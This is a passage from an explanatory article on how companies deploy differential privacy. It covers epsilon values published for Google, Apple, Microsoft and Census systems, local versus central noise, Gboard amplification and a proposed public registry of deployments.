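None of the dozens of projects in Ted's list of deployments uses metric privacy, though Ted calls the list almost certainly incomplete. The absence is most noticeable for location data, where geo-indistinguishability began. Google's reports on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic used ordinary differential privacy with ε = 2.64 per user per day, and Facebook's used ε = 2. Both companies already held the locations and added noise to the published totals, so a method for hiding a person's position from the collector would have been of little use.

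The US Census Bureau's demonstration tables on businesses are the closest example to metric privacy in the list, because they give different guarantees to businesses of different sizes. Like metric privacy, they give up a uniform guarantee to make the statistics more useful, but they don't use a distance between values. Apple's email method does use distances, to find the closest synthetic email. Its noise hides which email the device chose, and Apple describes no weaker protection for choices that are far apart.

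### What companies publish

Local noise has worked for estimating common values and simple averages because the deployments have large numbers of users. No published deployment trains a large model on gradients with strong, purely local noise, the case where the proofs predict the greatest loss of accuracy. The closest is a Google model that improves text selection on Android. Each device adds part of the noise, and Google gives ε only as "in the hundreds", according to Ted.

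Google has used amplification in practice to discover new words for Gboard, where a local ε of 10 gives a central ε of 0.32 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees cover one word, but a user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. Adding the ε values for all 60 words gives a central ε of about 19 and a local ε of 600.

| System | Published ε | What that ε covers | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPPOR in Chrome | 0.53 per report, 2.04 over a lifetime | One unchanging homepage | Little |
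| Apple emoji | Local, 4 | One user for one day | A lifetime limit |
| Microsoft app usage | Local, 1.672 | One user for six hours | Exact number of devices |
| Apple iconic scenes | Central, 1 | Not stated | Local ε, total over several histograms |
| Apple synthetic emails | None | Not stated | ε, δ, number of devices |
| Gboard in verified hardware | Central, about 4.7 after conversion | One device's upload | Settings supplied during the run |

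Ted warns against ranking companies by their ε values. An ε of 0.2 per user per day protects a single day's data better than an ε of 3 per user per month, but it adds up to 6 over a 30-day month. How sensitive the data is, how long a company keeps it and who can see it also matter.

Apple and Google also built an analytics system for their COVID-19 exposure notifications, with a local ε of 8. Its paper explains how the central ε depends on the number of participants, but doesn't give the minimum number or how often a phone reports.

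Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public registry of such choices years ago, and Tang and colleagues cited the idea when they criticised Apple. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) studied what people who build these systems would want from one. Harvard researchers have since opened a registry, and many practitioners in the study thought it could help the field develop shared standards, according to Harvard's engineering school.
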